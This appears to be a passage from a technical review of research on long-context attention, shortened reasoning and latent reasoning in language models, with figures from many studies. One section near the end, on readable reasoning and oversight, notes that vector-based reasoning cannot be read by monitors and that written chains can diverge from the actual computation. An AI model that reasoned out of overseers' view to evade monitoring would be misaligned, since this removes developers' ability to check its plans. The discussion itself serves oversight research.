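A model may also fail to use the memory it is given. *MEMENTO* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave models questions about whole books, along with search tools and a tool for saving notes before the context was cleared. GPT-5.5 answered 56.7% correctly with the full book in its context, but only 13.1% with the note-taking harness, where it never saved a note. GLM-5.3 fell less, from 74.3% to 69.3%. Belcak and colleagues had ordered the model to stop and write a recap, whereas this harness let the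 model decide. That may explain much of the difference between the two studies' results.

In the same study, the note-taking harness alone improved a small model's score only slightly. Qwen3-8B scored 34.9% when given as much of each book as fitted into its window, and 36.9% with the harness. Updating the model's weights by training it to take useful notes raised its score in the same harness to 67.8%, while it never held more than 20,000 tokens in its context. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) reports a similar gain from updating the weights of a model used in the recursive harness, where training on short tasks carried over to tasks 2 to 64 times longer.

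## Tests of new attention mechanisms and long-context training

Compaction and search shorten what a model reads. Developers can also change the model's attention mechanism or training. Some of these changes reduce the compute needed to process long inputs, and others make the model use long inputs more reliably. Announcements often don't distinguish between these benefits, but a model that needs less compute can make just as many mistakes as before.

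| Change | Effect on cost | Effect on accuracy with long inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying attention scores by the logarithm of the input's size | Almost none | Large gain in a small retrieval model |
| Attending only to a shortlist of documents | Answers up to 5.4 times faster | Large gain in the same model |
| DeepSeek's sparse attention | Much cheaper | About the same |
| Replacing most attention layers with linear ones | Much smaller cache | Unclear |
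| Gates that let attention heads output nothing | Almost none | Gain at 128,000 tokens in one model |
| FocuSFT, a training method | Training takes 1.71 times as long | Gain at up to 32,000 tokens in one model |

### Dilution in a retrieval model

The most direct test of the dilution theory is *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, July 2026). The researchers trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters to work as a search engine. Each short document in its context had a random four-digit code, and the model had to write the code of the document that answered a query. They trained it with only 256 documents in its context at a time and tested it with up to 10,000, or about a million tokens.

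The design rules out distance as a cause of failure. The model processes each document separately and numbers its tokens from zero, and the query always starts at position 300, so the query is never more than a few hundred positions from any document, however many there are. The design keeps the competition for attention weight, which the masking experiment of Du and colleagues removed while keeping the distance.

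But adding documents also makes the right one harder to pick out. Each of the 400 test queries has 24 look-alike documents in the full set. The 500-document set includes all 400 right answers, so it has room for only about 1% of the look-alikes. To show how much this matters, the researchers trained an ordinary search model from the same base model on the same data. It turns the query and each document into vectors and picks the document closest to the query, so extra documents can't change the right one's score. Its accuracy on MS MARCO, a set of web-search queries, still fell from 95.5% with 500 documents to 20.2% with 10,000. The language model matched it up to 1,000 documents, but then its accuracy fell much faster, to 0.2%.

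To find the cause, Gollapudi and colleagues looked at the output of attention in layer 19, just before the model writes the first digit. With 500 documents, the part of the output that came from the right document was 91% as large as the whole. With 10,000 documents, it was only 1% as large. The whole output shrank by only 36%, because content from wrong documents had replaced content from the right one. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in this layer still ranked the right document first for 33% of queries, but the model named it for only 19%. So some of the information was in the attention scores but was lost before the answer, as the dilution theory predicts. With 10,000 documents, most of the heads' rankings had failed too, and at least one head ranked the right document first for only 8% of queries.

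The growing number of competing documents explains only part of this. In the six heads that do most of the searching, the right document's share of the attention weight fell from 0.82 to 0.002, so its odds against all other documents fell by a factor of about 2,800. Having 20 times as many documents accounts for a factor of 20, which alone would have left the right document with a weight of about 0.2. The remaining factor of 140 arose because the right document's scores fell relative to the other documents' scores.

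The query's representation must have changed, because the model encodes the document in almost exactly the same way whatever else is in the context. The query attends to the whole collection in many layers before layer 19, so dilution in those layers may have blurred its representation. The additional look-alikes could also have blurred it, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

### What the remedies recovered

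Gollapudi and colleagues then tried three remedies. The first, Nakanishi's SSMax, here multiplies attention scores by a learned constant times the logarithm of the number of documents. The second is a learned sink, a constant added to the softmax denominator so that heads don't have to put all their weight on documents. The third is routing, which ranks the documents by their attention scores in layer 16 and restricts later layers to the top 256.

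| Right document named | MS MARCO, 500 documents | MS MARCO, 2,500 | MS MARCO, 5,000 | MS MARCO, 10,000 | HotpotQA, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 95.8% | 43.8% | 18.8% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Learned sink | 96.5% | 45.2% | 21.2% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| SSMax | 95.5% | 49.8% | 33.8% | 16.5% | 56.8% |
| Routing | 96.0% | 50.7% | 38.2% | 18.8% | 78.5% |
| SSMax and routing | 95.5% | 50.0% | 38.2% | 20.5% | 72.5% |
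| Search model | 95.5% | 52.8% | 38.5% | 20.2% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no special training | 95.0% | 52.0% | 35.0% | 16.2% | – |

(The paper's text gives slightly different figures for SSMax and the combination, such as 17.8% and 20.0% on MS MARCO with 10,000 documents.)

SSMax and routing raised the model's accuracy from near zero to roughly that of the search model. This is good evidence that dilution caused the extra drop in accuracy, since both remedies act on the softmax and little else. But neither remedy made the model clearly more accurate than the search model, whose accuracy on MS MARCO fell by 75 points without any dilution.

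The routing results suggest that most of the remaining errors come from failing to distinguish similar documents. With 10,000 documents, the shortlist contained the right document for 96% of queries, but the model named it for only 19%. The shortlist held 256 documents, as many as the model had in its context during training. Some of the answers scored as errors may be correct, because the test set may include documents that are counted as wrong but answer the query. A language model had removed such documents from the training data, but the researchers describe no similar filtering of the test set.

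Gollapudi and colleagues cite Gemini 3 Flash's decline as evidence that the collapse is not specific to their model. But Gemini stayed within 4 points of the search model at every size, so most of its decline probably reflects the harder choice. That explanation also fits Gemini's near-perfect scores in the tests by Banerjee and colleagues, where the padding could not be confused with the facts.

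Sharpening the softmax helps only partly, even in the small model. With SSMax and 10,000 documents, the right document's typical weight was 0.019, about 11 times higher than without SSMax but still very small. For most queries, the right document's lead was evidently below the threshold SSMax needs to preserve a token's weight.

The remedies also helped on LIMIT, which asks a different kind of question. Its documents are short biographies that list what a person likes, and a query might ask who likes Joshua trees. With 10,000 biographies, or about 1.7 million tokens, SSMax and routing together found a right answer for 13.5% of queries, compared with 1.3% for SSMax alone and 2.9% for the search model. The combination slowed the decline in accuracy but did not stop it, since it had scored 50.1% with 46 biographies.

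Routing also cut the time to answer a query over 10,000 documents from 4.5 to 0.8 seconds. But the KV cache for such a collection takes about a thousand times as much memory as an ordinary search index. The internal measurements come from two very small models, tested on up to 40 times as many documents as they were trained on. Dilution may therefore be milder in a large model trained on long inputs.

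### How DeepSeek's sparse attention selects tokens

DeepSeek applies a similar idea to single tokens in a full-size model. In the design that *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes, a small extra network called the lightning indexer gives every earlier token a score each time the model processes a new one:

score of token s = Σⱼ wⱼ × max(0, qⱼ·kₛ)

Here j runs over the indexer's heads, and the indexer's queries q, weights w and keys k are separate from those of the main attention. The model applies ordinary attention only to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. DeepSeek added the indexer to an existing model with full attention. It first trained only the indexer to imitate how full attention distributes its weight across tokens, and then trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens with the selection on.

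The indexer scores every earlier token because which tokens matter depends on the current query, which did not exist when the model processed the earlier text. The number of pairs it scores therefore still grows with the square of the length, as in full attention. It saves compute by calculating each score with few heads and low-precision numbers.

Suppose that attending to a token takes one unit of work and scoring it takes a tenth of a unit. For a new token after 128,000 others, full attention takes 128,000 units. The indexer takes 12,800 and attention to the 2,048 selected tokens takes 2,048, so full attention takes 8.6 times as much work as the two combined. At a million tokens, the ratio is 9.8, and the indexer accounts for 98% of the combined work. Under this assumption, the ratio stays below ten however long the input is.

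Several later papers try to reduce the remaining overhead. *IndexCache* (2026) reuses selections between layers, and *AttentionIndex* (2026) approximates the full scan with an index. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) lets a layer start with the previous layer's selection, which reduces waiting time but still scores every token.

DeepSeek found that its sparse-attention model was not substantially worse on short or long tasks than the model it was built from. DeepSeek also cites outside tests, including AA-LCR, on which the sparse model scored four points higher. The sparse model had additional training, which may explain the higher score. These results show that sparse attention uses less computation at about equal quality, but not that it is more reliable.

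Attending to only 2,048 selected tokens could in theory prevent dilution, because the softmax covers the same number of tokens however long the input is. The indexer also selects by rank, so a relevant token drops out only if 2,048 others outscore it. But GLM-5.2, which uses the same mechanism according to *Multi-layer Indexer*, lost half its accuracy on the longest inputs in Banerjee and colleagues' needle test. Selection didn't prevent those errors, though it may not have caused them.

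*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also compresses the cache, using two kinds of layers. One kind merges groups of neighbouring tokens into single cache entries and then selects among them. The other compresses the cache much more and attends to every entry. For a context of a million tokens, DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its cache. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that in the smaller V4-Flash, 21 layers select 512 entries each, and 20 layers read the whole cache at a compression of 128 to 1, which reduces a million tokens to about 7,800 entries. DeepSeek also says that its strongest V4 model beats Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic long-context tests, but the two models differ in so many ways that this is weak evidence about the attention mechanism.

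### Layers with a fixed-size memory

Linear attention removes the growing cache. A linear layer multiplies each token's key and value and adds the result to a fixed-size table of numbers, instead of storing every key and value. Each new query reads from this table, where older content gradually fades. Because the table doesn't grow, processing the millionth token takes no more computation or memory than processing the thousandth. But a fixed-size table can't hold every detail of an unlimited text.

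Hybrid models therefore keep some layers with full attention. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) report that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 69 linear layers and 24 global ones. They estimate that its cache for a million tokens takes about 24 gigabytes, roughly 107 times less than in a model of the same depth with ordinary attention. Most of the saving comes from their assumption that the global layers store keys and values in compressed form, which shrinks the cache by a factor of about 27. Removing the growing cache from 69 of the 93 layers accounts for the remaining factor of 3.9. For inputs below about 8,000 tokens, the linear layers' fixed-size tables take more memory than the growing cache.

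In test-time training, the model takes training steps on the input before it answers, so its weights store information from the text and act as a fixed-size memory. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues proposed a version called TTT-E2E in December 2025. Because the weights do not grow with the input, this approach should limit the computing resources needed for very long contexts, but it should be weakest at recalling minor details exactly. A model probably needs to be prepared for such updates to benefit from them. In *FOCUSFT*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2026) added one such training step to a model that normally runs without them, and most of its scores fell slightly.

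### Attention sinks in new designs

Rizwan and colleagues' September 2026 paper doesn't answer the question in its title, whether new designs fix attention sinks at a million tokens. They measured only models with about one million parameters, on inputs of at most 768 tokens. For Kimi K3, they describe a test procedure and set success thresholds in advance, but report no results.

The study's clearest finding is that models trained to predict every token put much more of their attention on the first token (31.6%) than models trained to predict only the final answer (4.9%). Both retrieved facts about equally well, but neither did much better than a model that picks an arbitrary value from the text. The tiny hybrid models didn't learn the retrieval task at all, so they provide no evidence about hybrids.

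The most promising fix for sinks is a gate, which multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1 so that the head can contribute nothing when nothing in the input is relevant. Rizwan and colleagues report that Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that gates cut attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% in a model with 15 billion parameters. After both models' context windows were extended, the gated model scored 58.8 on RULER at 128,000 tokens and the ungated model scored 31.7, which is evidence that gates improve reliability. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Next already uses such gates. In Rizwan and colleagues' tiny models, the effect of gates was smaller than the variation between training runs. The gates in these models mostly stayed open, probably because training was too short for them to learn to close.

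### FocuSFT

Pei and colleagues argue that attention sinks also interfere with learning, because in ordinary fine-tuning a model that attends mostly to the first tokens learns little about using the rest. Their method, FocuSFT, splits each training step into two parts. It first makes two quick updates on the current example, changing only a small set of temporary weights. It then updates the model's permanent weights with the temporary ones in place, and discards the temporary ones. During training, context tokens can also attend in both directions, so the first token is no longer the only one that every token can attend to.

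The share of attention that went to the content of the context rose from 13.5% to 41.4%. This figure comes from a single example of 4,096 tokens, and Pei and colleagues measured it with the two-way attention of training, which the finished model doesn't use. Accuracy is better evidence. On BABILong, which hides facts in long stories, it rose as follows:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
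|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.2% | 62.6% | 47.4% | 33.2% |
| Two-way attention only | 65.4% | 57.6% | 46.0% | 33.0% |
| Temporary weights only | 82.4% | 72.6% | 56.6% | 39.0% |
| Both (FocuSFT) | 84.4% | 72.8% | 57.6% | 42.8% |

These results don't fit the explanation about sinks very well. Pei and colleagues credit two-way attention with removing the sink, but two-way attention alone lowered accuracy, and most of the gain came from the temporary weights. When combined with those weights, two-way attention added 0.2 to 3.8 points, with the largest gain at 32,000 tokens. FocuSFT raised overall accuracy at every length tested, but accuracy still fell by half between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, about as steeply as with ordinary fine-tuning. The largest gains were on questions that combine several facts, while accuracy on single-fact questions at 16,000 tokens fell from 57% to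 52%.

### Longer training windows

If models handle long inputs badly because they saw too few in training, an obvious remedy is to train them on longer inputs. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) tested how this affects other abilities. They trained models of 20 to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens from long books and varied only the length of the training window. Scores on general language tests and on questions answered from memory peaked at a window of about 2,048 tokens and then declined. Prediction of ordinary text was best at about 8,192 tokens. The pattern was the same for all four model sizes.

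Their explanation is that a model with more relevant text in its context can look facts up and needs to store fewer of them in its weights. A second experiment supports this. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters on exam questions, each with eight documents, and varied how many of the documents came from the same subject as the question. Models trained with more relevant documents did better when the test also supplied helpful documents, but worse when it supplied none or misleading ones.

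This is a drawback of long training windows, but it doesn't show that they fail to improve the handling of long inputs. The first experiment tested models on short inputs, so it measured what they know and how well they process short texts. Developers can reduce the drawback by training mostly on shorter windows and extending them late in training. DeepSeek, for example, extended the window of V3.2's predecessor to 128,000 tokens in a separate stage.

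### Why full attention persists

Leading open models have reduced full attention but not eliminated it. Kimi K3 keeps it in about a quarter of its layers. DeepSeek-V4 has layers that attend to the whole context in compressed form, and DeepSeek-V3.2's indexer still scores every token.

The main reason is probably that a layer compressing the text has to select what to keep before the question arrives, whereas full attention can go back to any token. Compaction has the same weakness. Keeping a few full-attention layers takes far fewer computing resources than keeping them all, and the linear layers can handle the processing that doesn't need exact recall.

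Switching also takes a lot of compute. DeepSeek needed 944 billion tokens of extra training to convert a finished model. Many users would gain little, because a hybrid saves little computation on short prompts and can even need more memory. Kimi K3's predecessor, with about a trillion parameters, still used softmax attention in every layer.

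## Tests of shorter and hidden reasoning

New attention designs reduce the computation needed for each token in a long chain of thought, but the model still has to generate every token. Roughly half of the text in open models' chains seems to be unnecessary, but a model in everyday use has to decide when to stop without access to the correct answer. Developers can interrupt the model, train it to write less, delete text that is no longer needed, or have it reason in vectors instead of words.

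### Interrupting the model

Early stopping does not change the model's weights. Software pauses the chain of thought at certain points and checks for a sign that the answer has settled. If the sign is strong enough, the software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning. Many methods ask for a trial answer at every pause. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-32B, in which the model is asked how old Allen will be in 10 years if Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162.

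| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The right answer is 109, and the model finished on its own after 1,060 tokens. A rule that stops when two trial answers in a row agree would have ended the chain at 128 tokens with the answer 99, Allen's current age. A rule that requires three in a row to agree would have ended it at 1,024 tokens with the right answer, but because the trial answers also use tokens, it would have saved fewer than ten tokens.

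Dong and colleagues compared a trained stopping rule with the simplest alternative, cutting every chain at the same length. Across 15 combinations of model and task, the trained rule saved 22.7% of the tokens on average and the fixed budget saved 20.5%. The better method depended on the task. When at most 5% of questions could be lost, meaning that full reasoning would have answered them correctly but the shortened chain did not, the trained rule saved 17 percentage points more than the fixed budget for Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, but 14 points less on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Rules tuned on one benchmark and used on another exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of 44 pairs.

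Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, audited ten published methods on five open models. They recorded one full chain per question and replayed it for every method, so that all ten worked from the same text, and they counted trial answers as part of the cost. The table shows some of their average accuracies on mathematics and science:

| | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
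|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 38.1% | 51.3% | 29.7% |
| Full reasoning | 82.4% | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| PUMA | 79.9% | 78.4% | 72.0% |
| DEER | 77.3% | 74.0% | 71.5% |
| TERMINATOR | 45.0% | 63.3% | 28.6% |
| Best budget, chosen with the answer key | 89.4% | 89.1% | 85.8% |

DEER stops reasoning when the model is confident in its trial answer. PUMA waits until a trained detector flags redundant steps, then checks that the trial answer is stable and that the model is confident in it. TERMINATOR applies a classifier to the model's internal states. On R1-Qwen3-8B, it did slightly worse than no reasoning. The audit may be unfair to it, because Nguyen and colleagues retrained it only on mathematics problems, whereas *TERMINATOR* (2026) also used code and science. Statistical Early Exit was the only method that reliably kept full accuracy, but it used about as many tokens as full reasoning.

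Programming problems were harder for these methods. On LiveCodeBench, DEER lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 53.0% to 44.5%, and another method lowered it to 34.2%, below the 35.6% that the model scored without reasoning. A trial answer to a programming problem averages about 600 tokens and usually starts with template code, so the first few tokens contain little useful information. Some models also kept reasoning in the answer after the software had ended the chain, which cancels part of the saving.

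*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports a better trade-off when a probe that reads internal states is used to interrupt reasoning. This method cut 26% of the reasoning tokens while keeping 98% of full accuracy, or 39% while keeping 89%. Interruption can therefore probably remove about a quarter of the reasoning text while keeping accuracy nearly intact, which is much less than the measured surplus.

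### Length penalties

A developer can also train the model to stop sooner. The reward that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero was the same for a short right answer and a long one. A length penalty changes that. One typical version, RLOO-LP, gives a wrong answer nothing and a right answer

reward = 1 − α × σ((length − mean) / standard deviation)

The mean and standard deviation come from the correct answers to the same question. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at the mean length, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose α is 0.5 and correct answers to a question average 6,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 2,000. A correct answer of 4,000 tokens then gets a reward of 0.87, one of 6,000 gets 0.75 and one of 8,000 gets 0.63. Because the formula compares lengths only within a question, answers to a question that needs 20,000 tokens get no extra penalty.

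Other versions reduce the pressure to be brief on hard problems in different ways. ALP makes the penalty proportional to the share of attempts that succeed, so it falls mostly on easy questions. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes a coding agent with 4 billion parameters, applies no penalty up to N tokens. Beyond that, a successful run of n tokens has α × ln(n/N) subtracted from its reward, while failed runs get no length penalty. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) multiplies the reward by a length factor instead of subtracting a penalty, and claims savings of over 40% with no loss of performance.

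Cai, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ENTRA*, penalize repetition rather than length. They set aside tokens that seem important, judging by how confidently the model predicted them and how much later tokens attend to them, and reward variety among the rest. On Qwen3-8B, this shortened answers by 38% on three English mathematics benchmarks and by 54% on three Chinese ones, and accuracy rose slightly on both. The reward formula as printed has no term for whether the answer is right. This may do little harm on these benchmarks, where the model already got 80% to 96% right, but could do more on harder ones.

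ENTRA is not clearly better than other methods for training shorter reasoning. In the same comparison, an earlier method, LC-R1, shortened the English answers by 46%. The paper reports LC-R1's average accuracy loss as 0.93 points, but the loss calculated from the individual scores is 0.09. On the Chinese benchmarks, LC-R1 shortened answers by only 28%.

### SAGE

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, shortened chains without any penalty. They kept several candidate chains and ranked each by the average log-probability of all its tokens, whereas a model normally picks each token by that token's own probability. On 100 MATH-500 problems, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84% to 92% and cut the average response from 3,419 to 2,609 tokens. When the marker that ends the reasoning appeared, it was consistently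 the top-ranked choice.

The researchers conclude that models implicitly know when to stop. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that chains a model finds likely tend to be both short and right. The search also has to generate several chains to find one short one, so by itself it doesn't save computation. Their method, SAGE, therefore runs a step-by-step version of the search, and they use it mainly in training. Two of every eight attempts at a question come from SAGE and six from ordinary sampling, and the reward then favours whatever works. For Qwen3-8B, using a reinforcement-learning method called GSPO, the results were:

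| Benchmark | Before training | GSPO alone | GSPO with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 94.4%, 5,640 tokens | 94.6%, 4,342 | 94.4%, 2,753 |
| AIME 2024 | 73.2%, 15,920 | 73.0%, 10,544 | 73.7%, 8,547 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.3%, 18,342 | 66.2%, 14,082 | 66.0%, 9,183 |
| OlympiadBench | 46.6%, 11,707 | 46.6%, 7,964 | 46.7%, 5,436 |

The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* reports that the method halved the length on AIME 2025 "without losing accuracy". Accuracy actually fell by 1.3 points. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so that is less than half a problem and may be chance, and the other three benchmarks show no loss. (The article also attributes the 9,183 tokens to a different variant, which wrote 10,052.)

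GSPO alone achieved between 45% and 73% of the reduction, depending on the benchmark, so SAGE accounts for only part of it. The combined result is still the strongest of these results, because it roughly halves the text on hard problems as well as easy ones. However, the evidence comes mostly from mathematics and only from models with at most 8 billion parameters.

### The best length

In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three small models repeatedly with length penalties of different strengths and plotted accuracy against average response length. In most cases accuracy rose with length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 when its responses averaged about 6,600 tokens, but 19.5% when it was trained without a penalty and its responses averaged more than 12,000.

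The output limit might have caused the decline by cutting off the longest responses. To test this, Nohara and colleagues raised the limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens when testing their 1.5-billion-parameter model. The peak remained, and most responses that had exceeded the old limit also exceeded the new one. This rules out the idea that long responses only needed somewhat more tokens to finish, but responses that never finish could still cause part of the decline, because they fail under either limit.

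Too little and too much reasoning lead to different kinds of failure. The researchers sampled each question 16 or 64 times and recorded the most common answer. With short chains, the answers had not yet converged, and the most common one was often wrong. With long chains, the most common answer was right more often than at any other length, but the individual responses scattered more widely around it. Here is an invented case with two questions and 16 responses to each:

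| Length | Right responses, question 1 | Right responses, question 2 | Share of responses right | Most common answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 16 | 5 (7 others agree on a wrong answer) | 66% | 1 of 2 |
| Long | 11 | 9 | 63% | 2 of 2 |

Medium-length reasoning does slightly better when a user asks once, but long reasoning does better when the user generates 16 responses and takes the most common answer. So the extra reasoning in long chains had some use, but it made any single response less dependable.

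No single chain length is best for all tasks. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics benchmarks, accuracy kept rising with length for two of the three models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. Nohara and colleagues suggest that even the longest chains were too short to reach peak accuracy. A length penalty tuned on easier problems could therefore reduce accuracy on harder ones.

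### Effort settings and what developers already save

Effort settings let the user choose how long the model reasons. For a single question, lower effort usually means less text and a lower bill. Over a long task it can mean more of both, because an agent that thinks less at each step may need more steps. In ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort was the cheapest setting with both harnesses, probably because the model planned better and wasted far fewer moves.

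It is hard to say how much of the surplus text developers have already removed. Huang, Xia and colleagues cite a finding that DeepSeek-R1's responses on AIME 2025 were nearly five times as long as those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at comparable accuracy. Both models date from early 2025. GPT-OSS-20B was also much more concise than Qwen3-4B in tests by Guan and colleagues. Some developers can evidently train models to reason much more concisely than others do, so shortening a wordy open model's reasoning by 50% doesn't mean that the leading closed models' reasoning could be shortened as much. But these comparisons between developers don't show whether any one developer's chains are getting shorter from model to model. Showing that would require token counts for successive models at equal scores.

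### Deleting finished steps

Much of a chain consists of failed attempts and side calculations that the model no longer needs. *Free()* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes Free()LM, which removes them from the context while the model is still working. After every 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the software switches on a small set of additional weights, and the model rereads its chain. For each passage to delete, it writes only the opening and closing words. A program then cuts the passage out, the additional weights switch off, and the reasoning continues.

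To train these weights, Zheng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro propose about 8,000 deletions. They continued each chain eight times with the passage and eight times without it, and kept the 6,648 deletions that did not lower accuracy. The table gives averages over six difficult benchmarks:

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary / Free()LM | Response tokens, ordinary / Free()LM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 44.2% / 48.1% | 17,500 / 13,800 |
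| Qwen3-30B | 57.5% / 62.3% | 18,100 / 15,900 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.2% / 70.5% | 26,100 / 19,300 |

Part of the gain may come from the space that deletion frees in the window, which lets Free()LM write more in total. The ordinary versions of the two smaller models had a window of 32,000 tokens, while the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B, which gained least, had 128,000. Deletion probably also helps by breaking loops. In one test, 31 of Qwen3-8B's 480 chains reached the window's limit, and 26 of those were already repeating themselves.

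On questions where the ordinary Qwen3-235B wrote more than 80,000 tokens, it answered none correctly, whereas Free()LM answered about 50% according to the paper's abstract, or 28% according to its conclusion. The researchers acknowledge that there were few such questions. They also selected the questions by the length of the ordinary model's response, so the group consists of that model's worst runs. The ordinary model might also have answered some of them correctly on a second attempt.

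Free()LM reduced the memory used by Qwen3-235B's KV cache from 6.14 to 3.34 gigabytes per question, but responses took 56% longer. The delay arises because the model must write deletion commands, the software must reprocess the remaining text after each deletion, and the model sometimes rewrites deleted text that it should have kept. Zheng and colleagues estimate that editing the cache directly would reduce the delay to about 20%, but they have not built this into their serving software.

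### Feeding back a vector in place of a word

Unlike all of these methods, latent reasoning does not have the model reason in words. The best-known latent method is Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024. At each step of ordinary reasoning, the last layer produces a vector, the software uses it to pick one token, and the first layer receives that token as its next input. Coconut feeds the vector itself back in place of a token, as *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains.

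A vector can carry far more information than a token. Llama-3-70B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so choosing one conveys at most 17 bits. Each of its vectors has 8,192 entries of 16 bits, or 131,072 bits in total, nearly 8,000 times as much. Written reasoning passes on more than 17 bits per step, because later tokens can also read the keys and values in the cache. But each layer can read only what the layers below it produced earlier, so the last layer's result can get back to the first layer only through the chosen token.

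In principle, a vector can represent several possible next steps at once, so the model does not have to commit to one and backtrack later. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, describes work in which models follow several lines of reasoning in parallel this way. It also reports a proof that high certainty lets the model carry out steps precisely but keeps it from exploring.

A vector's advantage over a token is smaller than its size suggests, because small errors carry over from one step to the next. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that these errors build up. Choosing a token removes small errors, much as rounding does. If the vector is slightly off but still points to "6", the next step starts from exactly "6".

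Training is harder too. People and other models have written millions of reasoning steps to learn from, but nobody knows the right vector for a step. Coconut therefore replaces written steps gradually. It first trains the model on the full written chain, then replaces the first step with a vector, and the model has to predict the remaining steps from it. Each later stage replaces one more step until none remain in words. Another method, CODI, trains a model to match the internal states of a teacher that writes out its steps. Latent training with Coconut is also slow because each vector depends on the one before it, so the software must compute them in order, whereas it can process a written chain in parallel because all the words are already known.

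The results so far are modest. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studied Coconut and CODI in models with up to 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) tested whether Coconut explores several paths at once, but the model's reasoning pattern collapsed when it had to answer questions. Keeping some examples from earlier training stages improved accuracy substantially, which suggests that gradually replacing written steps with vectors had made the model forget how to reason in steps. *The Weight of Silence* argues from experiments with chess that what the model learned in its weights matters more than the vectors it passes along.

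### Looped models

A looped model instead passes each token through the same block of layers several times before producing the next one, which adds depth without adding parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) applied this idea at a much larger scale in a family of models called Ouro, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Ouro models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, running the block four times, reportedly match ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters on many benchmarks. According to the paper's controlled experiments, looped models use their knowledge better but don't store more of it.

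This saves memory more than computation. Four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take about as much computation as one pass through 10 billion, so the larger Ouro model needs nearly as much computation per token as the 12-billion-parameter models it matches.

Looping also doesn't remove the need for a chain of thought. Four passes are still a fixed number of layers, so the theoretical limits on a single pass also apply to them, and longer problems need more loops or more tokens. Today's reasoning models use more tokens. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, cite evidence that these models use about as much of their depth as their base models do, and that their gains come from longer contexts.

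### Readable reasoning and oversight

People or other models can check a written chain of thought for mistakes and for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't, but they cannot read a chain of vectors. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations jointly published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, in which they asked developers to consider how their design choices affect this kind of monitoring. Written reasoning is an imperfect record because, as Hu and colleagues describe, it can differ from the computation that produced the answer. Shortening it can also leave less to check. Nguyen and colleagues found that some right answers from interrupted chains came with weaker supporting reasoning than full chains provide. But a short chain is still readable, and a developer who uses Free()LM can save the deleted passages in a log.

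## Whether fixes would change the pace of progress

A developer who halves a model's reasoning text makes its answers cheaper once. A year later they still cost half of what they otherwise would, but prices are falling no faster than before. A one-time gain of this kind matters less and less compared with a change in the rate. Suppose some measure of ability doubles every four months:

| | Growth after two years | Growth after four years |
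|---|---|---|
| No change | 64-fold | 4,096-fold |
| A one-time doubling | 128-fold | 8,192-fold |
| A doubling time of three months | 256-fold | 65,536-fold |

Training models to reason seems to have both raised their abilities and sped up their improvement. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fitted best for three of the measures (Epoch's own Capabilities Index, the time horizons measured by the research organisation METR, and an index of mathematics tests). Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Heavier reinforcement learning and more computation per answer arrived in the same months, so Epoch doesn't credit the written reasoning alone. The fourth measure, a set of coding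 tasks that allows five attempts and no tools, showed no acceleration.

### What halving token use is worth

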